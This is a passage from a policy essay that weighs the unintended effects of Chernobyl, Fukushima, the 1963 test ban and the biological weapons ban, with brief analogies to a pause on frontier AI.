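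Chernobyl could still have prevented a recovery, though that is a weaker claim than saying it ended a boom. By the 1990s American interest rates were lower and some of the spare generating capacity was gone, so power companies might have ordered reactors again if the public had been less afraid.

### From reactors to lost years of life

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the missing plants led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, through air pollution from fossil fuels. They began with satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 to 2020. After a nuclear plant opened, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth, with no similar decline beforehand. The estimate of a fifth excludes China, where the improvement was larger and probably less relevant to the democracies.

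They then used a NASA formula to convert haze into fine-particle pollution, and the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index to convert pollution into life expectancy. Multiplying by the number of people living nearby, they estimated that each plant saved 816,058 years of life, or about 318 million years for 389 plants. They also extended the earlier growth of the United States and Britain, and estimated that the United States was missing 173 plants, a loss of 141 million years of life, and Britain 40 plants, a loss of 33 million.

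Measuring the air is better than assuming which fuels nuclear power replaces, as Poberejsky and Gex did. But the calculation still assumes that the plants not built since the 1980s would have reduced air pollution as much as those that opened after 2000. In the 1990s, Western companies built many gas plants, which emit far fewer particles than coal plants. An extra reactor in France might only have replaced power from another reactor.

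The calculation also multiplies 389 reactors by the satellite estimate for a whole plant, but plants often have several reactors (about 1.7 on average in the United States). It also gives a plant that would have opened in 2020 the same benefit as one that would have opened in 1987.

The table shows how much changing one assumption at a time affects the total. The first three rows use the results from Makarin and colleagues, and the rest are illustrations.

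| Assumption | Missing reactors | Lost years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 389 | 318 million |
| Adjust for national income | 882 | 720 million |
| Give each country its own trend | 787 | 642 million |
| Earlier growth lasts only 10 more years | 102 | 83 million |
| Chernobyl caused half the slowdown | about 195 | 159 million |
| Half the missing power would not have replaced fossil fuels | 389 | 159 million |
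| Count 1.7 reactors as one plant | 389 | 187 million |

Together, the four illustrations would cut the total to about 12 million years, which would still be a much greater loss than the direct harm from the radiation.

However, the estimate of 816,058 years per plant looks far too high, at least for the United States. According to a 2010 National Research Council study cited by Scientific American, replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. If "thousands" means 10,000 and each death takes away ten years of life, the total for 173 reactors over the full 38 years is about 6 million years, not 141 million. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s, and particles do more harm than scientists used to think, according to some newer research, but these probably don't explain a more than twentyfold gap.

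The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), also thinks the Chicago index is somewhat high. But he considers it almost certain that Chernobyl killed many more people by slowing nuclear construction than it did directly. That seems plausible if the accident caused even a modest share of the slowdown and coal supplied much of the replacement power.

Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the number literally and call their 2024 draft preliminary. A newer abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), raises the loss to 380 million years without explaining the increase, and adds evidence from the Soviet Union and China. In *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, Makarin has since announced a "major revision", so the figure may change again.

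### Old reactors that stayed open

Power companies built fewer new reactors, which should reduce the chance of a meltdown, but they also kept old ones running for longer. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the decline in democracies to longer construction delays, which prolonged the use of less safe plants.

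In the 2024 draft, Makarin and colleagues estimated accident risk from a reactor's age and design generation, using a database of incidents from 1950 to 2014. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere. Its predicted risk rose by 0.053, about a quarter of the average for all countries.

This is predicted from reactor age and design alone rather than counted from actual accidents, so it leaves out better training or maintenance, such as the improvements at American plants after Three Mile Island. The first reactor of the newer, safer generation didn't open until 1996, so many of the reactors that weren't built in the decade after Chernobyl would have had older designs.

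The smaller number of reactors also affects total accident risk more than the increase in risk per reactor does. The world has a little over 400 reactors. If the slowdown prevented another 389, there are about half as many as there would have been, so the average reactor would have to be about twice as risky to cancel out the benefit. If it were a quarter riskier, total accident risk would be roughly 0.5 × 1.25, or a little over 60% of what it would have been. This reasoning fails if new reactors would have replaced the old ones instead of adding to them. Makarin and colleagues don't estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown may have prevented.

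### Help from the coal and oil lobbies

Fear of radiation gave nuclear power's competitors an opportunity. Makarin and colleagues compared 381 American fossil-fuel companies with other political donors and matched the companies' donations to over 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills. After Chernobyl, but not before, members became less friendly to nuclear power when they received more fossil-fuel money. The change was greatest on close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear development.

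Donations from fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations in the election cycle after the accident, although the evidence is borderline. The increase came from more companies giving, while those that already gave didn't clearly give more.

Newspapers that relied more on fossil-fuel advertising printed more articles against nuclear power after the accident. Fossil-fuel companies hadn't increased their advertising, so editors may have been protecting revenue they already had.

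In Britain, Makarin and colleagues looked at speeches in Parliament from 1983 to 1989. Members sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more anti-nuclear speeches, but members sponsored by other unions did not. The members sponsored by miners' unions also didn't start talking more about hospitals or clean water, which suggests they weren't just more worried about safety in general.

This is good evidence that lobbies used the disaster, but weaker evidence that they stopped new reactors. In Britain, a central board made most nuclear decisions and Parliament rarely voted on them. In the United States, companies had stopped ordering reactors years before the donations went up. At most, lobbying probably made it harder to start again.

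### Russia and China

Reactor construction eventually became concentrated in less democratic countries. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that 94% of the reactors on which construction began over the past decade were Chinese or Russian designs. It lists ten construction starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* counts a second start in Russia.

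bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that China has 64 working reactors and is building another 37. According to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, China gained around 50 reactors over 20 years while the rest of the world lost about 50. Russia is the main exporter of reactors, and its state nuclear company, Rosatom, has taken on projects in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India.

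The timing doesn't fit the idea that Chernobyl pushed reactor building out of democracies and into other countries. Growth in those other countries should then have sped up, but Makarin and colleagues found that it stayed about the same or fell. The Soviet programme suffered badly, and Csereklyei reports that Russia didn't build a new plant until 2006. China's big expansion began in the 2000s, when its economy needed much more electricity.

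Demand probably explains much of China's nuclear growth. Even with its new reactors, China gets only about 5% of its electricity from nuclear power. Across the countries Csereklyei studied, a 1% rise in energy use led to a 0.3–1.3% rise in new nuclear construction the following year. Csereklyei found no significant effect from interest rates or inflation, which many accounts of the American decline emphasize, but had long data series for only a few countries.

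State support and industrial policy also helped. China's nuclear companies are state-owned and build a small number of standard designs. Around 2010, new reactors cost about $2,300–3,000 per kilowatt in Asia and the Pacific, compared with $4,500 in the United States and Europe. American power companies had ordered many different designs, each with its own licensing process, and later had to compete with cheap gas. Stricter safety rules, some adopted in response to accidents, also raised Western costs.

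Chernobyl probably weakened Western suppliers in the long run. As orders declined, fewer workers knew how to build a reactor, and mistakes by inexperienced workers caused expensive delays. When other countries wanted reactors decades later, Russia and China could offer recent experience and state loans. But some democracies stayed in the industry. Japan kept building reactors after Chernobyl, and so did South Korea, which became a democracy in the late 1980s and later built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

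### What buyers have to agree to

The move to Russian and Chinese suppliers raises the risk per reactor only if their reactors or conditions of sale are worse. The formal rules meant to stop buyers from developing nuclear weapons are fairly similar. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members have agreed that, except for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, they will sell reactors only to countries that accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities.

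Under American law, buyers need permission from the United States to reprocess fuel it supplied, a step that can separate plutonium for bombs. Russia sometimes reduces the same danger by taking used fuel back, as it agreed to do for the Bushehr plant in Iran. China has been less strict in at least one case. It kept building reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept full inspection, arguing that earlier agreements covered them.

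Safety depends much more on the buyer. The Suppliers Group has no comparable rule requiring customers to have a strong, independent safety regulator, so the same reactor could be safer in one country than another. We can't tell from accident records how large the difference is, because non-democratic countries under-report incidents, according to Makarin and colleagues. There is no good estimate of *k* here.

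### Safety rules after Chernobyl

Chernobyl also led governments and operators to check each other more closely. The Soviet authorities had waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and other countries learned of the accident when Swedish monitors detected radiation. Later in 1986, governments signed two agreements, one to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders and one to help each other in emergencies.

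In 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams to inspect members' plants. It works much like INPO, the American industry's own inspection body, and also keeps most of its findings private. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires member countries to maintain a nuclear regulator and submit regular safety reports for other members to question, but it has no penalties for poor safety.

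It's hard to tell how much difference these bodies made. Reactors might have improved without them, and outsiders can't easily assess WANO's work because of its confidentiality. Japan had joined the convention and its largest power company belonged to WANO, yet neither prevented the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

After the accident, engineers added neutron absorbers and control rods to RBMK reactors, made the emergency shutdown faster, and used more enriched fuel to compensate for the absorbers. New rules prohibited continuous operation at the low power levels where the reactor was unstable. Each change dealt with something that had contributed to the explosion, although Csereklyei notes that safety still depended heavily on quick, correct action by the staff.

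No RBMK reactor has had an accident like Chernobyl since 1986. The eleven still operating in 2013 had run for a combined total of nearly 300 years since then. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per year, there would still be about a 74% chance of no disaster in 300 years of combined operation.

Foreign governments also had some influence over which reactors stayed open. The European Union required Lithuania to close its two RBMKs as a condition of membership, and Lithuania shut the last one in 2009.

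## Fukushima: Germany's phase-out and Japan's restart rules

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling pumps. Three reactors melted down. Both Germany and Japan shut reactors in response. Germany then made its closures permanent by law, a ban that the United States did not impose after Three Mile Island. Japan wrote stricter rules and let owners apply to restart their reactors.

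### Germany's long exit

Well before Fukushima, Germany had planned to give up nuclear power. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that prohibited new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce. The last would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average, which would have kept some open into the 2030s.

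The extension lasted only a few months. On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami, the government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors. The shutdown was officially a three-month moratorium, but that summer parliament made it permanent and set closing dates for the other nine reactors, with the last due to close at the end of 2022. When Russia invaded Ukraine and gas ran short, the government let the final three run until 15 April 2023.

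So the 2011 decision was hasty, but it mostly restored a timetable that Germany had already chosen. Germany lost many years of nuclear power compared with the 2010 extension, but much less compared with the 2002 law, under which several of the eight reactors would have closed within a few years anyway. The cost estimates below assume that the reactors would have stayed open. That is reasonable, since the extension was in force when the accident happened, but it means the estimates measure the cost of leaving nuclear power more than the cost of reacting hastily to the accident.

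The phase-out was also popular. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported it, and traces the country's anti-nuclear movement to the 1970s.

### Rebuilding a Germany with its reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how every large German power plant would have operated if the closed reactors had kept running. A simple before-and-after comparison works only for the first year or so, because other changes also affected electricity generation. Between 2011 and 2015, coal became much cheaper and gas more expensive. Companies also opened and closed plants, and output of wind, solar and hydroelectric power more than doubled between 2010 and 2017.

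They started with hourly output figures for individual plants, which are available from 2015. They used about 4.5 million of these records to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicted how much electricity a plant would generate in a given hour from electricity demand, the weather, the plant's fuel costs and the amount of cheaper capacity available elsewhere. It treated each border connection as another power plant, whose output was negative when Germany was exporting through it.

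Jarvis and colleagues then ran the model for 2010–2017 twice, once with actual conditions and once assuming that the closed reactors were still running at 80% of capacity, which left less demand for the other plants to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

The model performed fairly well on data that wasn't used to train it, explaining 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual averages. Pollution monitors also recorded more fine particles on days when the model predicted higher output from nearby plants. However, this kind of model doesn't produce ordinary margins of error, so it's hard to say how precise the results are.

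### Coal instead of uranium

The table gives the average annual change in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 300,000 German households use in a year. The last column comes from a revised version of the analysis in Jarvis's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*. The revision extends the data to 2019 and assumes that the phase-out also led to more wind and solar power.

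| Source | Change, 2019 paper | Share of lost nuclear output | Change, 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 | – | −56.4 |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 54% | +17.1 |
| Net imports | +10.2 | 19% | +14.0 |
| Gas | +8.3 | 16% | +6.4 |
| Lignite | +6.1 | 11% | +6.4 |
| Oil | +0.4 | 1% | +1.8 |
| Wind and solar | 0 (assumed) | 0% | +15.0 (mostly assumed) |

(The increases in the revision add up to about 4 TWh more than the lost nuclear output.)

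According to the 2019 paper, hard coal replaced more than half of the missing electricity. Lignite, a soft brown coal, is even dirtier but was cheaper to burn, so lignite plants were already running much of the time and had less room to increase output. In the first year after the closures, they produced noticeably more only when demand was low.

Germany sold more electricity abroad than it bought with or without the phase-out, so the term "net imports" is slightly misleading. The phase-out cut its net exports from about 27 TWh a year to 17, and its neighbours had to make up the difference. Jarvis found the change was largest at the borders with Denmark, France and the Czech Republic.

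These figures are consistent with the fall in Germany's hard coal output, from 94 TWh in 2010 to 84 TWh in 2017. Over the same period, renewable output rose by 97 TWh, while nuclear output fell by 64 TWh. A defender of the phase-out can therefore say that renewables replaced the reactors, but most of that new wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open.

### From $12 billion to €3 billion

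Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution in Germany, around 900 of them from hard coal. They combined each plant's extra output with its reported emissions and earlier estimates of the harm from about 400 large European coal plants.

They valued each death at $7.9 million, a standard kind of figure based on how much people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. This puts the cost of the deaths at $8.7 billion a year. They added $1.8 billion for climate damage, $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity generation and $0.2 billion for illness, then subtracted $0.2 billion for lower accident risk and less nuclear waste. The total is about $12 billion a year.

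They also made a second estimate from the readings of pollution monitors near the plants. It came to just under 500 deaths a year, but it counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and pollution travels much further.

When Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published the study in a journal under the same title, they put the cost at €3–8 billion a year. The 2020 thesis has a central estimate of about €3 billion, and its calculations explain most of the drop:

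- **Value of a life:** Jarvis used €2.56 million per death, about a third of the earlier value. He also tested €6.7 million.
- **Number of deaths:** The estimate fell from about 1,100 a year to 700, partly because the extra wind and solar power meant less coal. The new figure also leaves out gas and oil plants, which had accounted for about 80 deaths.
- **Carbon:** Jarvis left out climate damage, because the European Union caps total emissions from power plants. If German plants emit more, other companies under the cap have to emit less.
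- **Running costs:** He allowed more for the cost of keeping old reactors going, including investments of about €500 million per reactor.

The value assigned to a life makes the biggest difference. Changing only that value, to $3 million, would reduce the original total from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion. The estimated number of deaths has fallen by less than 40%, while the estimated cost has fallen by about 70%. A claim that the original study overstated the harm fourfold therefore depends mostly on the value assigned to a life.

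### Objections to the German estimate

A common objection is that the phase-out made Germany build renewables faster. After Fukushima, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%, a difference of about 30 TWh a year. The 2019 paper left this out of its main estimate. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out caused all 30 TWh, the estimated annual cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The 2020 version made this the main assumption and also included a 60 TWh case, in which the phase-out reduced coal burning in some of the later years.

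There isn't good evidence on which assumption is right. German wind and solar farms received a guaranteed price, so higher market prices after the closures gave investors little extra reason to build. But the phase-out may have made voters and politicians more willing to pay for renewables, and a model of power plants can't measure that.

Other critics make Germany's choice look much worse by comparing it with a scenario in which the country also built new reactors. IENE's *How Germany's Nuclear Phase Out Backfired* reports a later analysis which found that investing in new nuclear plants instead of renewables would have cut emissions more and saved €330 billion. Keeping an existing reactor open is a far easier decision than building a new one. The comparison with new plants is much more speculative because it depends on how cheaply Germany could have built them, and Western companies have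 had a poor record with construction costs since the 1980s.

The other big uncertainty is the risk of an accident like Fukushima in Germany. Jarvis and colleagues valued accident risk and waste together at $3 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, in the middle of the usual range. Even at $30, the phase-out would have reduced those costs by only $2 billion a year.

They also worked out how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. At $12 billion a year, bringing the closures forward by a decade would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate they cite for Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany during those 21 years would need to be about one in three. At the revised cost of €3 billion a year, the chance would need to be a little under 10%.

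The real chance was probably much lower. One estimate they cite gives a 50% chance of a Fukushima-scale accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. Even using the 60-year figure, Germany's chance of such an accident was about 1% over 21 years. Germany is densely populated, so an accident there might cost more than Fukushima did, but the phase-out would break even only if it cost about ten times as much. Someone exceptionally averse to rare disasters could still prefer to close the reactors.

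### Japan's way back

Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors and got nearly 30% of its electricity from them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Afterwards, the reactors that were still running went offline one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities mostly didn't let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two reactors then restarted and ran for about a year, but Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

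Japan's old nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012, the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a more independent body led by five commissioners whose appointments need parliament's consent.

The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013. Owners had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, install backup power and cooling that would still work if the main systems failed, and build protected emergency control centres. They couldn't have important safety equipment on an active fault. The rules also applied to existing reactors, whereas the old regulator had little legal power to demand upgrades at plants it had already approved.

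The process has been slow. The owner of the Onagawa-2 reactor applied for the NRA's approval in December 2013, received it in February 2020 and returned the reactor to commercial operation in December 2024, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF, 2026). Most of the reactors that restarted sooner were pressurised-water reactors. Onagawa-2 is a boiling-water reactor, like those at Fukushima, and this type needs more complicated upgrades.

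JAIF reports that 15 reactors, with a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, had restarted by spring 2026. That is a little under half of the 33 that owners have not permanently closed. The number running on a given day is often lower. Onagawa-2, for example, was offline for an inspection from January to May 2026.

The NRA doesn't approve every restart application. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* counts 25 applications to restart existing reactors. In 2024, the NRA found that one of them, Tsuruga-2, didn't meet the standards because of an active fault under the site. Tokai-2's owner stopped work in 2023 after discovering gaps around the steel reinforcement of the plant's new seawall. Some of the delay came from real defects, as it did at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

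Some of the delay came from politics. One example is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA gave permission in December 2017, but the governor of Niigata Prefecture didn't consent until November 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. The licence doesn't require local consent, but by custom companies in Japan don't restart reactors without it. The NRA also caused part of that delay by barring TEPCO from operating the plant for more than two years over security lapses. The reactor restarted in January 2026.

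Nobody knows how much safer Japanese reactors have become. None of the restarted reactors has had a serious accident, but they have run for only about 100 years combined, which is far too little to measure the risk of a meltdown.

### Deaths from expensive electricity

When Japan halted its reactors, power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, generally by more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these increases to estimate how much less electricity people used when prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather. They concluded that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

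Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put this more carefully in a research brief. They compared the deaths from higher prices with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Their data came from Japan's largest cities, so the four-year comparison depends on extrapolating the results to the rest of the country. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still reports extra deaths during cold weather but no longer compares them with deaths from the accident.

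The mechanism is plausible, since people who can't afford to heat their homes are more likely to die in winter. The size of the effect is less certain, because the government was also urging people to save electricity after the disaster, and they may have turned down their heating for reasons other than price. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have since counted more than 2,300 deaths related to the disaster and its aftermath, well above the 1,232 in the comparison.

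The comparison is also flawed because shutting the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The government had to judge whether the shutdown would prevent more deaths than it caused, which depended on the chance of a second accident at a plant with similar weaknesses. That chance was probably higher in Japan in 2011 than in Germany, because Japan has far more earthquakes and tsunamis and its old regulator had just failed badly. But Neidell and colleagues counted only the deaths from higher prices, not those from the extra air pollution.

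A milder policy might have avoided some of these deaths. The government could have let the safest reactors run while their owners upgraded them, or paid more towards poor households' heating bills. Unlike Germany, Japan has been able to restart some of its reactors. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) reports that Japan's gas-fired electricity generation has fallen every year since 2017, as reactors have returned.

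### A different hazard or a different operator

Germany's ban did a lot of harm, but very little of it came from pushing nuclear work to less accountable actors. No German company ran a secret reactor. Siemens, the country's main nuclear supplier, left the business in 2011 and dropped a planned joint venture with Russia's Rosatom.

Foreign reactors could have supplied some of the missing electricity, but even if they had supplied all of the extra net imports, the displaced share would have been only 19% on the 2019 figures, or 25% on the revised ones. The real share was probably much smaller, because reactors are cheap to run and usually operate whenever they can, so the foreign ones had little spare output to sell. French and Czech reactors had public regulators and followed the same European safety directives as German ones, so the risk ratio would have been close to 1. By the *s* × *k*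 test, the ban cut the accident risk from the closed reactors by at least three quarters.

The phase-out did harm because coal plants replaced the reactors' electricity, and their air pollution killed people. At $3 per megawatt-hour, avoiding the reactors' accident risk and waste was worth about €150 million a year. The air pollution deaths cost about €1.8 billion a year, 12 times as much, even with the lower value of a life. On these numbers the phase-out was an overcorrection, since Germany could have kept the reactors open under stricter rules and closed coal plants first.

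The coal plants weren't less accountable than the reactors in any obvious way. They were legal and had to report their emissions, which let Jarvis and colleagues estimate the deaths plant by plant. Many belonged to the same four companies that owned Germany's reactors, and the phase-out made those companies' coal plants more profitable.

A government that fears that a ban will push development to less accountable actors needs inspectors, export controls or agreements with other countries. These wouldn't have helped Germany, which needed to make its replacement power cleaner or delay closing its reactors until a cleaner replacement was ready.

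A ban on frontier AI could cause substitution as well as displacement. Hospitals and companies might go back to older models or slower methods, and some people might die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure.

Germany mostly replaced nuclear power with coal power because the electricity is equally useful and the country already had plenty of coal plants. Many AI customers could similarly make do with last year's models. But a government that wants a military advantage over its rivals would need newer ones, so it would have a much stronger reason to continue the banned work itself.

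## Two weapons treaties: nuclear tests and biological weapons

After Germany closed its reactors, nobody had much reason to run one in secret, but weapons are harder to give up because each government has to worry that its enemies are cheating. The history of two Cold War treaties shows what armed forces did when some weapons work became illegal. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons.

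The United States and the Soviet Union joined both treaties. They then did all their nuclear testing underground, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme behind a civilian front.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT) but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands within hours. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that more than 230 people had to leave three nearby atolls.

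The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that people on Rongelap, one of these atolls, received an average external dose of 1,900 millisieverts (mSv). A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv, according to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016). The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its 23 crew members later died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that radiation certainly played a role in his death.

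The accident made fallout a political issue around the world. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a ban on all further testing, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. President Eisenhower complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

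But the pressure took nine years after Bravo to produce a treaty, and there was a great deal more testing in between. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all fitting in last-minute tests before a voluntary moratorium began that autumn.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. The 178 tests in 1962 are still the record for a single year. Critics of an AI pause fear a similar rebound, though the Berlin crisis and pressure from both countries' armed forces would probably have led to a lot of testing even without a moratorium.

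### Why underground tests stayed legal

The negotiators' main problem was how to detect secret tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can collect from the air, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake. In 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could detect atmospheric tests as small as 1 kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to 5 kilotons.

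Within months, the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests decided that this was too optimistic. It argued that far more earthquakes resembled small tests than the experts had assumed, so a treaty would need many more inspections. But the office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so highly classified that nobody discovered the error for several years, and by then it had helped to stall the talks.

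The two sides also haggled over the number of inspections. The United States originally wanted 20 a year, then 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than 3. He hated the idea of foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

Some American officials were willing to accept imperfect monitoring. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, thought monitoring would be good enough if the risk of getting caught discouraged cheating. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty than with one. But conservative senators wanted a foolproof system, and the military chiefs wanted to keep testing. The physicist Edward Teller, a prominent opponent of a ban, argued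 that the Soviets could muffle underground explosions.

The Arms Control Association reports that in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested leaving out underground tests, which would avoid the issue of inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August. Eisenhower had proposed a similar deal in April 1959, but the Soviets rejected it because they wanted a comprehensive ban. Before settling for a partial ban, the superpowers carried out 179 more tests above ground or under water, most of which the 1959 proposal would have prohibited.

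### Where the tests went

The table compares 1954–1963 with 1964–1973, using Fedchenko's annual counts. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| Tests | 1954–63 | 1964–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric: United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 402 | 0 |
| Atmospheric: France, China | 4 | 51 |
| Underground: all countries | 140 | 575 |
| Total | 546 | 626 |

The treaty did not reduce testing. Total tests rose by about 15%, so on a simple count the displaced share, *s*, was about 1.15. Only 2 of the Soviet Union's 221 tests through the end of 1963 were underground, but all 494 of its later tests were. The United States had started moving its tests underground earlier. More than half were underground in 1962, as were 43 of 47 in 1963, so the treaty probably contributed less to the American change.

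France and China refused to sign the treaty, which they considered hypocritical, and carried out 69 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980. These tests should not count as displacement, because neither country was taking over work that the superpowers had abandoned. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China had been working on one since the mid-1950s. France had also tested underground in Algeria before it began atmospheric tests in the Pacific in 1966, and it moved underground again in 1975.

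### What happened to the fallout

Atmospheric tests by all countries had a combined yield of about 440 megatons, according to UNSCEAR. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* lists France's share as 10 megatons and China's as 21.9. Nearly all of the French and Chinese total came after the treaty, which means the worldwide average fell from more than 20 megatons a year in 1945–63 to about 2 in 1964–80.

The average person's annual dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 mSv in 1963 and was below 0.006 mSv in the 1990s, a drop of about 95%. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because the 1963 peak followed an exceptional burst of testing. But many of the radioactive substances in fallout decay within months or a few years, so the dose could fall quickly only if countries stopped adding large amounts of them to the air.

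The radiation dose from fallout at its peak was small, about the same as a chest X-ray, but everyone on Earth received it. Burr and Montford cite a tentative estimate from American health agencies in 2001 that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. Another decade of atmospheric testing at the same pace would probably have killed thousands more people.

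When the ground contains an underground nuclear explosion, fallout is negligible compared with an atmospheric test, but gas and debris sometimes escape, according to the United Nations. UNSCEAR reports that 32 underground tests in Nevada, about 4% of all American underground tests, contaminated land outside the test site. It has no complete list of such tests for other countries.

With *s* at 1.15, the ban would have failed to reduce the harm from fallout only if the average test after the ban had been at least 87% as harmful as the average test before it. The real figure was far lower. Almost all the work continued, much of it in secretive military programmes, but the public was still much safer from fallout.

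The ban did very little to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Burr and Montford think it made weapons development easier for the superpowers by making underground tests routine. The Nuclear Museum quotes the US State Department as acknowledging that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The treaty probably also removed the main reason for public protest by removing most of the fallout. Governments did not agree on a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996.

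Kennedy had also hoped that the ban would keep other countries from getting the bomb. In 1963 he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only eight have openly tested one, four of them after the treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, also quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty helped because underground tests are much more expensive. That is plausible, but later agreements and security guarantees from the superpowers also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons.

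### The Dugway sheep

No accident like Castle Bravo led to the ban on biological weapons. The closest event was in March 1968, when an open-air nerve gas test went wrong at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. The gas killed thousands of sheep on nearby land (estimates range from 3,000 to more than 6,000).

The next year, President Nixon ordered the first major review of American chemical and biological weapons policy in more than 15 years. In November 1969, he renounced biological weapons.

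Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*, an advocacy article that doubts the usual account of the incident, says the sheep deaths played a greater role in Nixon's decision than any other event. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* is less convinced and points out that the Dugway test involved a chemical weapon, not a biological one. If Nixon was mainly reacting to the sheep deaths, nerve gas was the obvious thing to give up, but the United States kept its chemical weapons.

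*Biological warfare* describes another motive as more plausible. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people, and American planners worried that poorer countries would use them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. The United States, with its large nuclear arsenal, had little to lose by discouraging everyone from developing them.

The Dugway accident probably helped bring about the review. Congress was already angry about the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, and the accident added to the pressure. Britain was also proposing a treaty that covered only biological weapons, which gave Nixon a way to respond to the critics without giving up nerve gas.

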